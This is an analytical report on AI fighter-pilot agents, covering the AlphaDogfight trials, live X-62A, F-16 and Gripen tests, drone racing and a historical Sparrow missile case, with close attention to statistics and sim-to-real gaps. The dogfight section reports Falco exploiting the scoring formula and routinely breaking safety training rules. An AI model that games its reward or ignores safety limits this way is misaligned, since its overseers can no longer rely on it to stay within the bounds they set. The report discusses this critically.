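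In 300 test bouts, the version that Lockheed entered in the final won 191 and lost 57, while the first version had won 157 and lost 105. But Lockheed had developed all the opponents, which were the first version of the agent and the two shooters. The first version also beat a copy of itself 58–18, which is odd because two identical agents should finish roughly level. Pope and colleagues do not explain this result.

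### Why attacking head-on paid off

Heron published less about Falco, so most public information about it comes from Bell's interviews. Heron trained Falco for about five weeks against a league of 102 agents that had different rewards, controls and network designs. Aviation Week gives the total as at least 4 billion training examples, equivalent to 30 years of flying. The article also mentions billions of dogfights, but that many could not fit into 30 years, which is fewer than 16 million minutes, so the examples were probably single moments within fights.

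Falco usually turned straight towards its opponent and attacked head-on. The scoring formula shows why this worked. If two aircraft approach each other head-on at a combined 1,500 feet a second, they cross the gun zone, from 3,000 to 500 feet apart, in 1.67 seconds. Over that distance the damage rate rises steadily from 0 to 1 a second, averaging 0.5, so an agent that keeps its aim throughout does 0.83 points of damage. That nearly destroys the target in a single pass, without a long struggle to get behind it.

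Both aircraft can score during such a pass, so small differences in aim and in how long each keeps attacking decide the outcome. An agent that breaks off at 800 feet does only about 0.65 points of damage, because it gives up the most valuable part of the zone. Pope and colleagues think something like this happened in the final. Their agent scored 7 per cent more shots than Falco, but from farther away, and it seemed to stop attacking inside 800 feet to prepare for the next pass. In most bouts it did not survive the first exchange, and Falco finished with little health left.

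Bell gave Aviation Week a different explanation. He said that Falco flew more smoothly because it adjusted its controls only about ten times a second, and that it gained whenever Lockheed's nose drifted outside the cone. But Lockheed's higher shot count suggests that distance mattered more than steadiness. Pope and colleagues suspect that their own training was partly to blame. In some of it, they gave aircraft ten times the normal health for more shooting practice, and they never gave the agent data on its opponent's remaining health. The agent therefore had little reason to finish off a badly damaged enemy.

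American training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to take gunshots at an angle of more than 135°, where 180° is nose to nose. Javorsek said that Falco and Banger both routinely broke these limits in their match. Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of its opponents, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Banger said that training had made him uncomfortable with shots that the rules forbid, and that Falco exploited this.

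Pilots would not have to follow the limits in a war, so Falco may have exposed a weakness in how they train. But the limits also have a purpose in combat, since a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range can fly into the wreckage. The contest rules that Pope and colleagues list include no penalty for colliding or for hitting debris.

The scoring also gave agents little reason to avoid risk. Bell told Sandboxx News, in *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*, that Falco would take a 51 per cent chance of a kill going into a neutral pass. If the other 49 per cent meant its own destruction, an air force that fought this way would lose 49 aircraft for every 51 it shot down. A win with almost no health left counted as much as a win without damage, although a real fighter that badly damaged might not get home. Bell said that Heron could adjust Falco to give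 more weight to its own safety.

### What the headset and perfect information contributed

Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor and former F-16 pilot, told Sandboxx News that the hardest part of a dogfight is perceiving what the adversary is doing. Pilots watch for tiny changes in the other aircraft's tilt that reveal its next turn. The simulator gave Falco exact values for that tilt and its rate of change. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that such perfect information is unrealistic.

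Banger sat in a chair with replica controls and watched the fight through a virtual-reality headset. APL had worked with current and former pilots on the display, which was supposed to give him the same information the agent received. It showed the enemy's distance, relative altitude and closing speed, and an enlarged outline of the enemy aircraft. An arrow-like icon showed where to look when the enemy was out of view, and the screen flashed red when the enemy was scoring hits. Few of these aids would be available in a real dogfight, but Banger still had to look at and interpret each item while flying, whereas Falco received all of them at every step.

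The virtual reality headset probably hurt Banger's performance. Bell said it put him at a disadvantage, and the Georgia Tech Research Institute, one of the eight competitors, noted that fighter pilots don't typically train in virtual reality and that the outcome might have been different in their own environment. On the other hand, Banger's chair never moved, so he felt no g-forces when he made several 9 g turns in the last bout. In a real aircraft, he would have felt nine times his normal weight during those turns.

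Separating these effects would require further bouts, for example with the agent receiving information about its opponent a quarter of a second late or with realistic errors. None of the published accounts describes such a test. Pope and colleagues list imperfect information among the things to add to the simulator before their agent could fly a real aircraft.

### Differences of one part in a million

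The Lockheed team also found that the same agent sometimes won a fight on one computer and lost it on another, because its neural networks produced slightly different outputs on different types of graphics processor, the chips that run them. Given identical inputs, the outputs differed by about 0.000001. Pope and colleagues suspect that the chips rounded numbers differently.

A tiny error can grow during a dogfight because each decision changes the situation in which the agent makes the next one. If a difference of one part in a million doubled every second, it would become about a million times larger after 20 seconds, and a bout could last 300 seconds and include 15,000 decisions. Pointing the nose a small fraction of a degree off can also leave the target just outside the gun cone, after which two otherwise identical fights take different courses.

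To fix this, the team truncated the agent's inputs to six decimal places and its control settings to two, then retrained all the networks on the truncated numbers. This removes most tiny differences between chips, but a few can remain. For example, two chips that calculate throttle settings of 0.4999999 and 0.5000001 would still send 0.49 and 0.50 to the aircraft.

Pope and colleagues don't report how often outcomes changed, and an agent could keep the same average win rate even if many bouts ended differently. But a replay of one famous victory is poor evidence of skill, and testers need many bouts on the hardware that will fly. Real sensors introduce errors far larger than one in a million, so an agent's sensitivity to small changes also matters outside the laboratory.

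### How much five wins in five prove

Suppose Falco had the same chance, p, of beating Banger in each bout, and no bout affected another. Its chance of winning all five would be p⁵. A two-sided 95 per cent confidence interval leaves 2.5 per cent at each end, so its lower limit is the value of p at which five straight wins would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

p = 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 0.48

The score alone is therefore barely consistent with an even match, in which Falco would have had a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five bouts. For n straight wins, the lower limit on its win probability is 0.025^(1/n). A sixth win would have raised that limit to 0.54, but Falco would have needed 36 straight wins to raise it above 0.9.

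The bouts were not really independent, so they are weaker evidence than the formula assumes. Banger could learn during the event, unlike Falco, and he changed tactics for the last bout. The first four bouts followed much the same pattern and may have tested the same weakness four times. However, Banger never fired in the five bouts, and an equally matched opponent probably would have. Falco was very likely the better fighter under these rules, but five bouts are too few to show whether it would have won 70 or 99 per cent of a longer series.

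A larger problem is that Banger was only one pilot, and more bouts against him would not have solved it. A pilot who had practised in a headset or was willing to fly at Falco head-on might have done better. DARPA planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base so that other pilots could try it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*. DeMay and colleagues report no scores from such bouts in their 2022 account, yet they conclude that AI agents could surpass "human experts".

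Lockheed's agent adds a little support. Pope and colleagues report that it also beat a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, by taking head-on and side shots and exploiting his mistakes. They don't name him, so he may have been Banger again. The lower limit on the agent's win rate is again 0.48. Combining the two scores into ten wins in ten would raise the limit to 0.69, but that would be an average for two different agents, perhaps against the same pilot. Pope and colleagues also had an interest in the result, since they were Lockheed researchers and Javorsek himself.

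### DARPA's claims for the trials

DARPA officials mostly described the result narrowly. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek said that the AI had beaten a pilot consistently "in this limited environment". He said the aim was to earn fighter pilots' respect by showing that an agent could quickly learn basic manoeuvres and use them in a simulated dogfight. Justin Mock, who commentated on the final for DARPA, told viewers that the trials were in no way "definitive" about what AI pilots could do in future. Before the match, DARPA had told The Daily Beast that the programme's success did not depend on whether the human or the machine won.

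Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office responsible, told Aviation Week that the agency chose dogfighting because it was a "closed-world problem", one with fixed rules that an algorithm can learn well. He thought machines were still a long way from the broader judgement needed to manage a battle. His explanation is a reasonable defence against the complaint that the contest was unrealistic. DARPA wanted software to handle the turning and shooting while the pilot directed several aircraft, and a gun duel was a sensible first test of the software's part.

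David Honey, the agency's acting deputy director, was less careful. He said in a speech opening the final that the tools were now ready for weapons designers to use, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The contest did not test this claim. The agents had not yet flown with noisy sensors, a wingman or a real aircraft, and DARPA's live flights came later.

### Chinese reports and later studies

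In June 2021, *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, reported that Chinese pilots were losing to AI in simulators too. The War Zone's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights* relays the story from another state outlet, *Global Times*. Fang Guoyu, a pilot who had done very well in a real air combat exercise, said the AI was not difficult to beat at first. He later beat it narrowly with a carefully planned tactic, and in the next session it used the same tactic to beat him. His brigade commander, Du Jianfeng, praised the AI's "errorless tactical decisions".

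The story doesn't give the score, aircraft type, rules, or what the AI could see. It comes entirely from state media, which have reasons to advertise Chinese technology, although The War Zone found it notable that they chose to show a top pilot losing. *AI-Piloted Fighter Jets* (Schneier, 2021) quotes an assessment from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the claims deserved caution but were plausible, given what Falco had done the year before. If the description is accurate, the Chinese system kept learning from the pilots it fought, an important difference from Falco.

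The Chinese air force appears to have used the system to train pilots, and Gorton and colleagues found that most research on machine-learned air combat behaviour is also meant for training. A good training opponent doesn't have to win. Gorton and colleagues cite a study that asked 25 pilots what they wanted from such agents. The pilots considered it essential that an agent behave the same way each time in basic training, so an unpredictable opponent would suit only later stages.

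A Chinese military research centre claimed a win with real aircraft in 2023. According to the South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report*, its AI flew a small drone against one that a person controlled from the ground, and the team stopped the fight after about 90 seconds because the human could not escape. Using real aircraft avoids some doubts about simulated physics. But a person flying a drone remotely has a poorer view than a pilot in a cockpit and can't feel the aircraft move, and a single stopped fight gives almost no information about how often the AI would win.

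Some later headlines describe work that involved no human opponent. The Star's *China’s red-eye AI just killed human pilots’ last hope to win* (2025) describes software that predicts an aircraft's next manoeuvre by watching its control surfaces, such as its elevator. In simulations, the software reduced targeting errors to less than two metres, a tenfold improvement on older methods. This could help an anti-aircraft gun, but accurate prediction is only one part of winning a fight, and the reported figures measure targeting error rather than victories over pilots.

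A Swiss group has built a system that could produce better evidence. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained agents with JSBSim and connected them to VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations already use. People can join from a mock cockpit, on either side and in teams. The agents won 80 per cent of ten-against-ten battles, but their opponents were software that chose at fixed rates between attacking, manoeuvring for position and fleeing. The researchers plan to record how people fight the agents and to collect feedback from real pilots, but they have not yet published any results against people.

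## From simulator to real fighters: the X-62A, F-16 and Gripen E, 2022–2026

Falco beat Banger 5–0 with perfect information about a simulated opponent. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme then moved to real aircraft. Agents first flew a modified F-16 in December 2022 and dogfought a crewed F-16 in September 2023. American and Swedish teams have since flown agents with simulated missiles and live sensor data, on a fleet F-16, and in long-range combat scenarios. Each test replaced only part of the simulation with real equipment, and none has a published win-loss record.

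### First flights on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Engineers can reprogram its flight controls to make it handle like other aircraft. In The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024), a Lockheed Martin engineer explains that an agent sends commands to the jet as it would to a simulated model of the jet. The agent can therefore use the kind of controls it trained with to fly a real aircraft.

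According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), AI agents piloted the X-62A on 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. A DARPA programme and an AFRL programme shared the flights. DARPA's agents dogfought computer-generated opponents, and AFRL's fought a simulated adversary beyond visual range. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) lists EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory as the suppliers of the dogfighting agents. Shield AI had bought Heron Systems, the developer of Falco, in 2021.

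The weapons were simulated too, so these flights mainly tested whether agents trained on simulated physics could fly a real jet, and they could. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He did not say what the differences were, so they could have been as minor as a slightly wider turn than predicted or as serious as a delay that made the agent overcorrect. After the 2023 dogfights he said that gaps between simulated and real tests remained, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024).

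By the end of September 2023, the team had made 21 test flights and changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to the Air Force article *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Engineers uploaded some changes while the jet was waiting to take off, and the crew could switch between versions of an agent during flight.

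Such fast revision helps research but complicates validation, because evidence from a successful flight of one version may not apply to later ones. The number of lines of code changed is also a poor measure of how much the agents changed, because a neural network's behaviour depends on numbers it learns in training, and retraining can alter all of them without anyone editing the code.

### Keeping a live dogfight safe

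The agents had won in simulations that lacked rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure, Hefron told reporters (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*). The team added these rules before the live dogfights. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* lists other requirements in the agents' training, including avoiding collisions, obeying combat training rules and keeping a clear line of fire. Falco had routinely broken some of the combat training rules against Banger.

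Besides training, the team relied on what the X-62A's operators call safety trips, which are coded limits on how the jet may fly and how close it may come to the ground or another aircraft. For example, if a jet in a dive needs 3,000 feet to pull out, code can compare that figure with the remaining height many times a second and intervene before the margin runs out, whatever the agent commands. A fixed limit like this still applies after engineers replace the agent. An official told AFRL that the design of the safety trips let the team fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours.

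Two pilots sat in the X-62A as the last safeguard, and each could disengage the agent independently. Test planners also raised the difficulty in stages. The X-62A first flew defensively, then attacked, and finally met the F-16 nose to nose. Starting on the defensive makes sense because the human pilot in the F-16 behind controls much of the distance and can break off. An attacking agent has to judge how fast it is closing, and in a nose-to-nose pass both aircraft close the gap at once.

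In those passes the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. That is probably their combined closing speed, since dogfights usually take place below the speed of sound, although Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the speed as Mach 2. At 1,200 miles an hour, the jets would close a 2,000-foot gap in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot needs a few tenths of a second to react, and the jet then needs time to turn, so the pilots could not have relied on intervening at the last moment, and most of the protection had to come from the separation and the coded limits.

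The pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. The Debrief quotes Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, as saying that there were "no violations of the training rules". This is the strongest published result of the campaign, and it answers one criticism of Falco, since an agent can evidently learn to dogfight within the rules.

Twenty-one flights is still a small sample. Even if no pilot took over on any of them, the true takeover rate could have been as high as 13 per cent, because at that rate the chance of 21 flights without a takeover is (1 − 0.13)²¹, or about 0.05. That calculation also assumes that every flight tested the same agent, which was not the case. DARPA and the Air Force did not report in their announcements how often the coded limits intervened. An agent that needed frequent correction would be less safe on another aircraft than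 one that needed none. Valpiani acknowledged in DARPA's video about the tests that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems.

### Who won the dogfights

DARPA and the Air Force have not published a win-loss record for the September 2023 engagements. Defense One reports that officials withheld it for "national security reasons". Hefron said that asking who won did not capture the purpose of the tests, which was to show that the team could test such agents safely. Defense News reports that the engagements lasted two weeks and that the X-62A started some of them at a disadvantage. Without both the win rate and the starting positions, outsiders cannot tell whether the agents kept their simulated advantage in real flight.

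The claim that the AI and the human were about even comes from Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, who was describing a later flight. On 2 May 2024 he sat in the front seat of the X-62A while agents flew it against a crewed F-16. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2024) describes manoeuvres at more than 550 miles an hour and five times the force of gravity. Flying, also citing the Associated Press, reports that the jets came within 1,000 feet of each other, half the closest distance in September.

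The following week Kendall told a conference in Washington that "it was roughly an even fight", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force’s Kendall* (2024). He had watched three versions of the agent in "about 10 or a dozen" situations, against a pilot with two or three thousand hours of experience. He thought the agent would have beaten a less experienced pilot.

Kendall was a well-placed witness but hardly neutral, since he was already planning to buy AI-enabled drones to fly alongside crewed fighters and credited the programme's success with helping him decide. He gave no score and did not explain what counted as winning. Even 12 scored fights split 6–6 would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 21 to 79 per cent for the AI's win rate, and each of the three versions would have had only about four fights.

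SlashGear's *A Human Pilot Battled An AI-Controlled F-16 In A Real Dogfight* later attributed his remark to the Air Force, without naming him or giving its date, and placed it in an account of the 21 earlier flights.

Two other claims are even harder to assess. In December 2023 Kendall said that DARPA had briefed him on fights between crewed and uncrewed aircraft in which "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but he did not specify whether the fights were simulated. In April 2024 Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's co-founder, told The War Zone, "We win 99.9% of engagements with our fighter jet AI pilot." This is a company claim, made without details of the opponents, rules or number of fights. If Tseng meant live fights against experienced pilots, his figure would be hard to reconcile with what Kendall described the following month.

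In the live dogfights of 2024, human operators locked onto the targets while the AI flew, according to a spokesman for the test wing at Edwards cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. The fights therefore tested how well the agents flew against a human opponent, but not whether they could find one.

### Evading a simulated missile

An error in the simulated aircraft can make an agent fail even if its tactics are sound. *BVR Sim* (2026) measures this effect entirely in simulation. An agent trained only with an F-16 won 52.8 per cent of 960 fights in that aircraft against a scripted opponent. In an F/A-18, it won 22 per cent of its fights with control settings suited to that jet, but only 1.9 per cent with the F-16's settings. The same change of settings in an F-22 reduced its win rate from 80 per cent to zero.

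Each comparison used the same agent and changed only the controller that turned its commands into movements of the aircraft. The researchers could recover only summary results from this older experiment, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the differences are too large to ignore.

HAVE REMY, a project that ran through 2025, tested one way of protecting an agent from such errors. Students at the Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division, on agents that evade missiles. They used domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training. If an engine is estimated to take one second to respond, the simulator might pick a random value between 0.7 and 1.3 seconds for each practice run. An agent trained across this range should cope if the real figure is 1.2 seconds.

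In ordinary training the agent searches for the policy π that earns the highest expected reward J(π, ξ₀), where ξ₀ is a single set of simulator settings. With randomisation it maximises the average over many settings,

E[J(π, ξ)]

where ξ changes from run to run. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, told the magazine Aerospace America that the hope was for real-world dynamics to fall within the variations the agents had trained on. The method has a cost, because a policy that works across a wide range may be worse at the true settings than one trained on exactly those. It also cannot prepare an agent for an effect that the simulator leaves out altogether.

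Lockheed produced dozens of agents and promoted the best from simple simulations to more detailed ones. At least five reached the final phase, which consisted of about half a dozen flights in autumn 2025. The crew took off, chose a scenario and an agent on a tablet, and handed over control. Each run ended when the agent evaded the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit.

Both the missile and the warning the onboard AI received were simulated, although Defense One (2026) reports that the AI "detected the missile". The flights therefore tested whether the agents' manoeuvres carried over to a real aircraft, but not whether they would defeat a real missile or whether a real sensor would give the warning in time.

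The participants agreed that the manoeuvres carried over to real flight. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" across more than 100 test points, which are individual test runs or conditions. It gives no measurements, such as the distance between the predicted and actual flight paths. The participants did not measure success by the share of missiles evaded, because escape was impossible in some scenarios.

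Lockheed says its engineers also worked in the opposite direction, recreating in the simulator behaviour they had seen in flight. This let them find a fault, correct it and test the correction within hours. If a simulator can reproduce a known failure, engineers have some reason to trust it when they test the repair, but it may still miss failures that nobody has yet seen in flight.

Most of the agents' manoeuvres looked familiar to the pilots, but some did not. One agent turned left by rolling right and pushing the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Wang described one of the flights as "extremely nauseating". A simulated aircraft has no crew, so nothing discourages an agent from such a manoeuvre unless designers penalise it. The manoeuvre might be acceptable on an uncrewed aircraft.

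### Intercepts with a live infrared sensor

Flight tests of AI agents have usually fed them simulated sensor data so that engineers can isolate one problem at a time, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. In April 2026, the HAVE HEAT tests gave agents on the X-62A live data from a Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that finds aircraft by their heat. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Air Force and Lockheed disclosed the tests on 4 August.

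The X-62A made 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38, a crewed training jet, over eight flights. An intercept meant flying to a position from which a fighter could attack. This time the AI locked onto the targets itself. Unlike a radar, an infrared sensor gives off no signal that could reveal the aircraft, but it measures a target's direction much better than its distance. An agent trained with exact positions would have to cope with that uncertainty.

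HAVE HEAT is the most direct test so far of the assumption that simulated sensor data resemble real data. The result is encouraging, but the test was limited. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), the X-62A used the pod to track the T-38 and then passed the data to the agent, so the agent may have received a fairly clean estimate of the target's movement. Lockheed does not say whether the T-38 tried to escape or whether decoys, cloud or other aircraft were present.

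The company also leaves out the number of attempts. If there were 27 attempts and all succeeded, the lower limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would be about 87 per cent under those conditions. If there were 40, the observed rate would be 68 per cent. The head of Skunk Works nevertheless claimed that the AI could "effectively and reliably" act on sensor data "aboard an operational combat aircraft", although the X-62A is a research aircraft.

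In a parallel test campaign, HAVE HOLIDAYS, testers installed an agent from another developer and tried stronger rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits their users set. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, an Air Force announcement carried by EIN Presswire, also says that the next upgrade will include a radar. This should allow a harder test, since an enemy can jam a radar.

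### An ordinary F-16

The X-62A is a one-of-a-kind aircraft built to accept experimental software. VENOM, a joint Air Force and DARPA programme, is meant to show that agents can also fly standard fighters. It adds a kit that connects to an F-16's flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control.

Smith (2026) reports in *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* that the modified jets began airworthiness flights in June 2026 and flew under AI control in July. The change of aircraft matters because an agent that suits the X-62A's controls could behave differently on a jet with a different response delay. A group of converted F-16s will let testers check whether an agent performs consistently from one aircraft to the next. DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had controlled the aircraft,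 but published no measurements of how well it flew and reported no combat against a crewed jet.

VENOM aircraft will next serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which aims to develop agents for combat beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side. This is much harder than a duel because agents will have to share information and decide which aircraft should attack which target. AIR also aims to make its models more predictive. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general managing the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform and how far people could trust it in war.

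### Gripen E flights beyond visual range

Swedish tests had already used agents in long-range scenarios on a standard type of fighter. On 28 May and 3 June 2025, an agent called Centaur flew a Gripen E, with a safety pilot aboard, over the Baltic Sea against a second Gripen flown by a human. Centaur had learned by playing against itself. It came from the defence company Helsing, which worked with the aircraft's manufacturer, Saab. The companies said that Centaur manoeuvred the jet and issued commands to fire (Taylor, 2025, *AI agent completes air combat test flight on Gripen E fighter*).

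This test, against a crewed opponent, was more demanding than the X-62A's first long-range engagements, which were against an adversary that existed only in software. But the companies' account includes no score, no description of what the human pilot was allowed to do, and no details of the simulated missiles, which can decide the outcome at long range.

RBC-Ukraine's *Saab протестировала собственные ИИ-агенты в управлении истребителем Gripen E* reports that Saab announced its own agents on 3 November 2026. These agents had also flown a Gripen E in scenarios beyond visual range. According to Airforce Technology, Saab claims that the agents trained in simulation and that real flights then validated the capability. The report doesn't give the number of flights or their results. Such flights could validate the agents for particular scenarios if the agents met a standard Saab had set beforehand,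 but the announcement doesn't describe one.

Saab expects operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*. Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen* quotes more cautious remarks, in Swedish, by Peter Nilsson, who heads the company's advanced programmes. He said turning the flights into a reliable capability was the harder question. He also claimed that one hour of simulated flying on Saab's new computing system can generate data equivalent to a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, of human flying. So much practice makes an agent less likely to meet an unfamiliar situation within the simulator, but any error in the simulated radar would affect all of that practice.

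### Drone racing: correcting a simulator with flight data

Races between small drones have produced published scores against named human champions in real aircraft, which the fighter tests have not. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that an agent called Swift raced three champions around an indoor track with seven gates. Each race lasted three laps of 75 metres. The human pilots wore headsets that showed video from their drones, had a week to practise, and flew drones of the same weight, shape and power as Swift's.

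Swift learned to fly in simulation, and its developers then used real flights to correct the simulator. They flew the drone around the track while a motion-capture system, a set of external cameras, recorded its exact position. This let them calculate two kinds of error. One was the difference between how the simulated and real drones moved:

real acceleration = simulated acceleration + residual

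If the simulator predicts an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared and the drone achieves only 18.5, the residual is −1.5. For each new moment in the simulation, the software looked up the most similar moments in the flight recordings and used their residuals to estimate the correction. This method is k-nearest-neighbour regression, where k is the number of recorded moments used for each estimate.

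The other error was in Swift's estimate of its own position and motion, which it calculated from an onboard camera and motion sensors. These errors varied even under similar conditions, so a single correction was not enough. The developers used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts a range of likely errors, and had the simulator draw from that range. Swift then trained further in the corrected simulator and raced without the external cameras.

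| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of 25 races, or 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 39 to 79 per cent. The score shows that Swift could compete with the champions, but doesn't by itself prove that it was better than them. Swift recorded the fastest race time, by half a second. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate, and two from flying more slowly.

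The comparison was fairer than Falco's match against Banger, but not perfectly equal. Swift responded in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots. A drone flying at 22 metres a second travels 4 metres in the time between the two. Swift also had motion sensors, while its opponents could not feel their drones accelerate, but the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as fast as Swift's. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that people coped better with crashes and changes in lighting than Swift did.

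A team from Delft University of Technology succeeded in April 2025 without motion capture, which the organisers of a race in Abu Dhabi had banned. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, relied on domain randomisation, varying most of the simulated drone's properties by 40 or 50 per cent for many of their agents. They also used images from real flights to correct the camera's alignment. Their drones won a knockout tournament in which each round was a single race:

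| Round | Delft drone | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | 17.18 seconds | no time |
| Semi-final | 16.59 seconds | no time |
| Final | no time | no time |

None of the three human opponents recorded a time against the Delft drones, so the tournament offers no direct comparison of finishing times. The pilots' other recorded times ranged from 19.71 to 24.07 seconds, which suggests that the Delft drones were faster. The Delft drones were far from flawless, though, and other AI teams lost to people.

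Bahnam and colleagues also checked their simulator against real flights. It predicted completion times well but crash rates poorly, because it did not properly model errors in the drone's vision. A fighter simulator could similarly predict turns accurately but misjudge how often an agent loses sight of its opponent.

People can still win under other conditions. *On Your Own* (2025), from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, reports that the human pilot was faster than the autonomous drone, at 5.04 seconds against 5.60.

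A drone race leaves out most of what makes combat hard to simulate. The gates were fixed, and Swift had a map of them. Its opponent did not hide, jam its camera or shoot at it. Swift won most of its races without taking the other drone into account, but a fighter agent that ignored its enemy would soon be shot down. The scoring was also simple, since the first drone to complete the laps won, and a crash put no pilot's life at risk.

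Racing teams can also collect data on the track where they will compete. Air forces can do something similar for their own aircraft by using the X-62A's flights to correct a simulated F-16. To correct a simulated enemy missile in the same way, they would need recordings of that missile in flight, and to correct simulated enemy tactics, they would need recordings of enemy pilots in real combat.

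## Predicted and actual results in war: the Sparrow missile and the Battle of 73 Easting

Combat occasionally provides data that simulator builders lack, and two American cases are unusually well documented. In Vietnam, the radar-guided Sparrow missile succeeded far less often than it had in tests. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Battle of 73 Easting, a tank battle in the Iraqi desert, was so one-sided that analysts rebuilt it vehicle by vehicle in a computer model, then changed the conditions to see which ones had affected the outcome.

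### The Sparrow in tests and in Vietnam

The AIM-7 Sparrow was the longer-range of the two missiles that F-4 Phantom fighters carried. The fighter's radar illuminated the target and the missile steered towards the reflection. The other missile, the Sidewinder, usually homed on heat.

In 1968 the US Navy asked Captain Frank Ault to find out why its missiles were performing so badly. Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), usually called the Ault Report, found that Navy and Air Force pilots had fired almost 600 Sparrow and Sidewinder missiles since June 1965, with about one kill for every ten attempts. *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield*, from the Washington think tank CSBA, reports that crews in the Rolling Thunder bombing campaign hit with 27 of 340 Sparrows (8 per cent) and 29 of 187 Sidewinders (16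 per cent).

Ault's team divided a Sparrow shot into stages. Each figure below is the proportion of attempts that got through one stage, and multiplying the figures in a column gives the overall success rate.

| Stage | Tests of new missiles | Fleet firings in the US | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar system and missile work | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Rocket motor fires | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Crew fires correctly | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
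| Fuze works | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Whole shot succeeds | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The combat figure is higher than CSBA's 8 per cent, presumably because the two sources count different firings. The 57 per cent is the Navy's measurement of new missiles under test conditions, not a pre-war forecast. A planner who expected the same figure in war would have overestimated it by a factor of more than four. Most of the drop had already appeared when ordinary squadrons fired the missile at home.

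### Which test assumptions failed

The Sparrow's designers optimised it for large bombers flying straight at high altitude, but over Vietnam its targets were small fighters that turned. Launching it took about 5.2 seconds: 3.8 for the radar to settle and the crew to prepare the missile, and 1.4 after the pilot squeezed the trigger. That delay would hardly have mattered against a bomber in steady flight, but a fighter turning at ten degrees a second would change its heading by 52 degrees in that time.

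Many of the fights also took place at low altitude, where thicker air slows a missile sooner and shrinks its weapon engagement zone. The F-4's computer still calculated that zone for a high-flying bomber, so crews had to judge the range by what Ault's team called "eyeball and intuition". When experienced pilots from a Navy test squadron practised on an instrumented range, they took about half their simulated shots from outside the zone.

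For much of the war, American rules also required crews to identify an aircraft by sight before firing. This often removed the Sparrow's main advantage, which was that it could hit a radar contact too far away to see. If a crew recognised a MiG two nautical miles ahead and the aircraft were closing at 1,500 feet a second, the gap would shrink by 1.3 miles before the missile launched. The remaining distance might be too short for the missile to steer. The pilot also had to watch the enemy through the canopy while the missile information appeared on displays down in the cockpit.

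Another assumption failed because of maintenance. The production tests used new missiles and concentrated on the missile rather than the whole system. At sea, the same missile went through many cycles of loading, flight and unloading before anyone fired it. The newest F-4 radar system ran for only five to ten hours between failures, and its built-in tests traced a fault to a replaceable part 18 per cent of the time. In combat, a quarter of the rocket motors failed to fire, mainly because engineers had adapted a missile meant for a launch rail to a launcher that ejected it from the aircraft. According to the report, missiles that loading crews handled like bombs also often failed.

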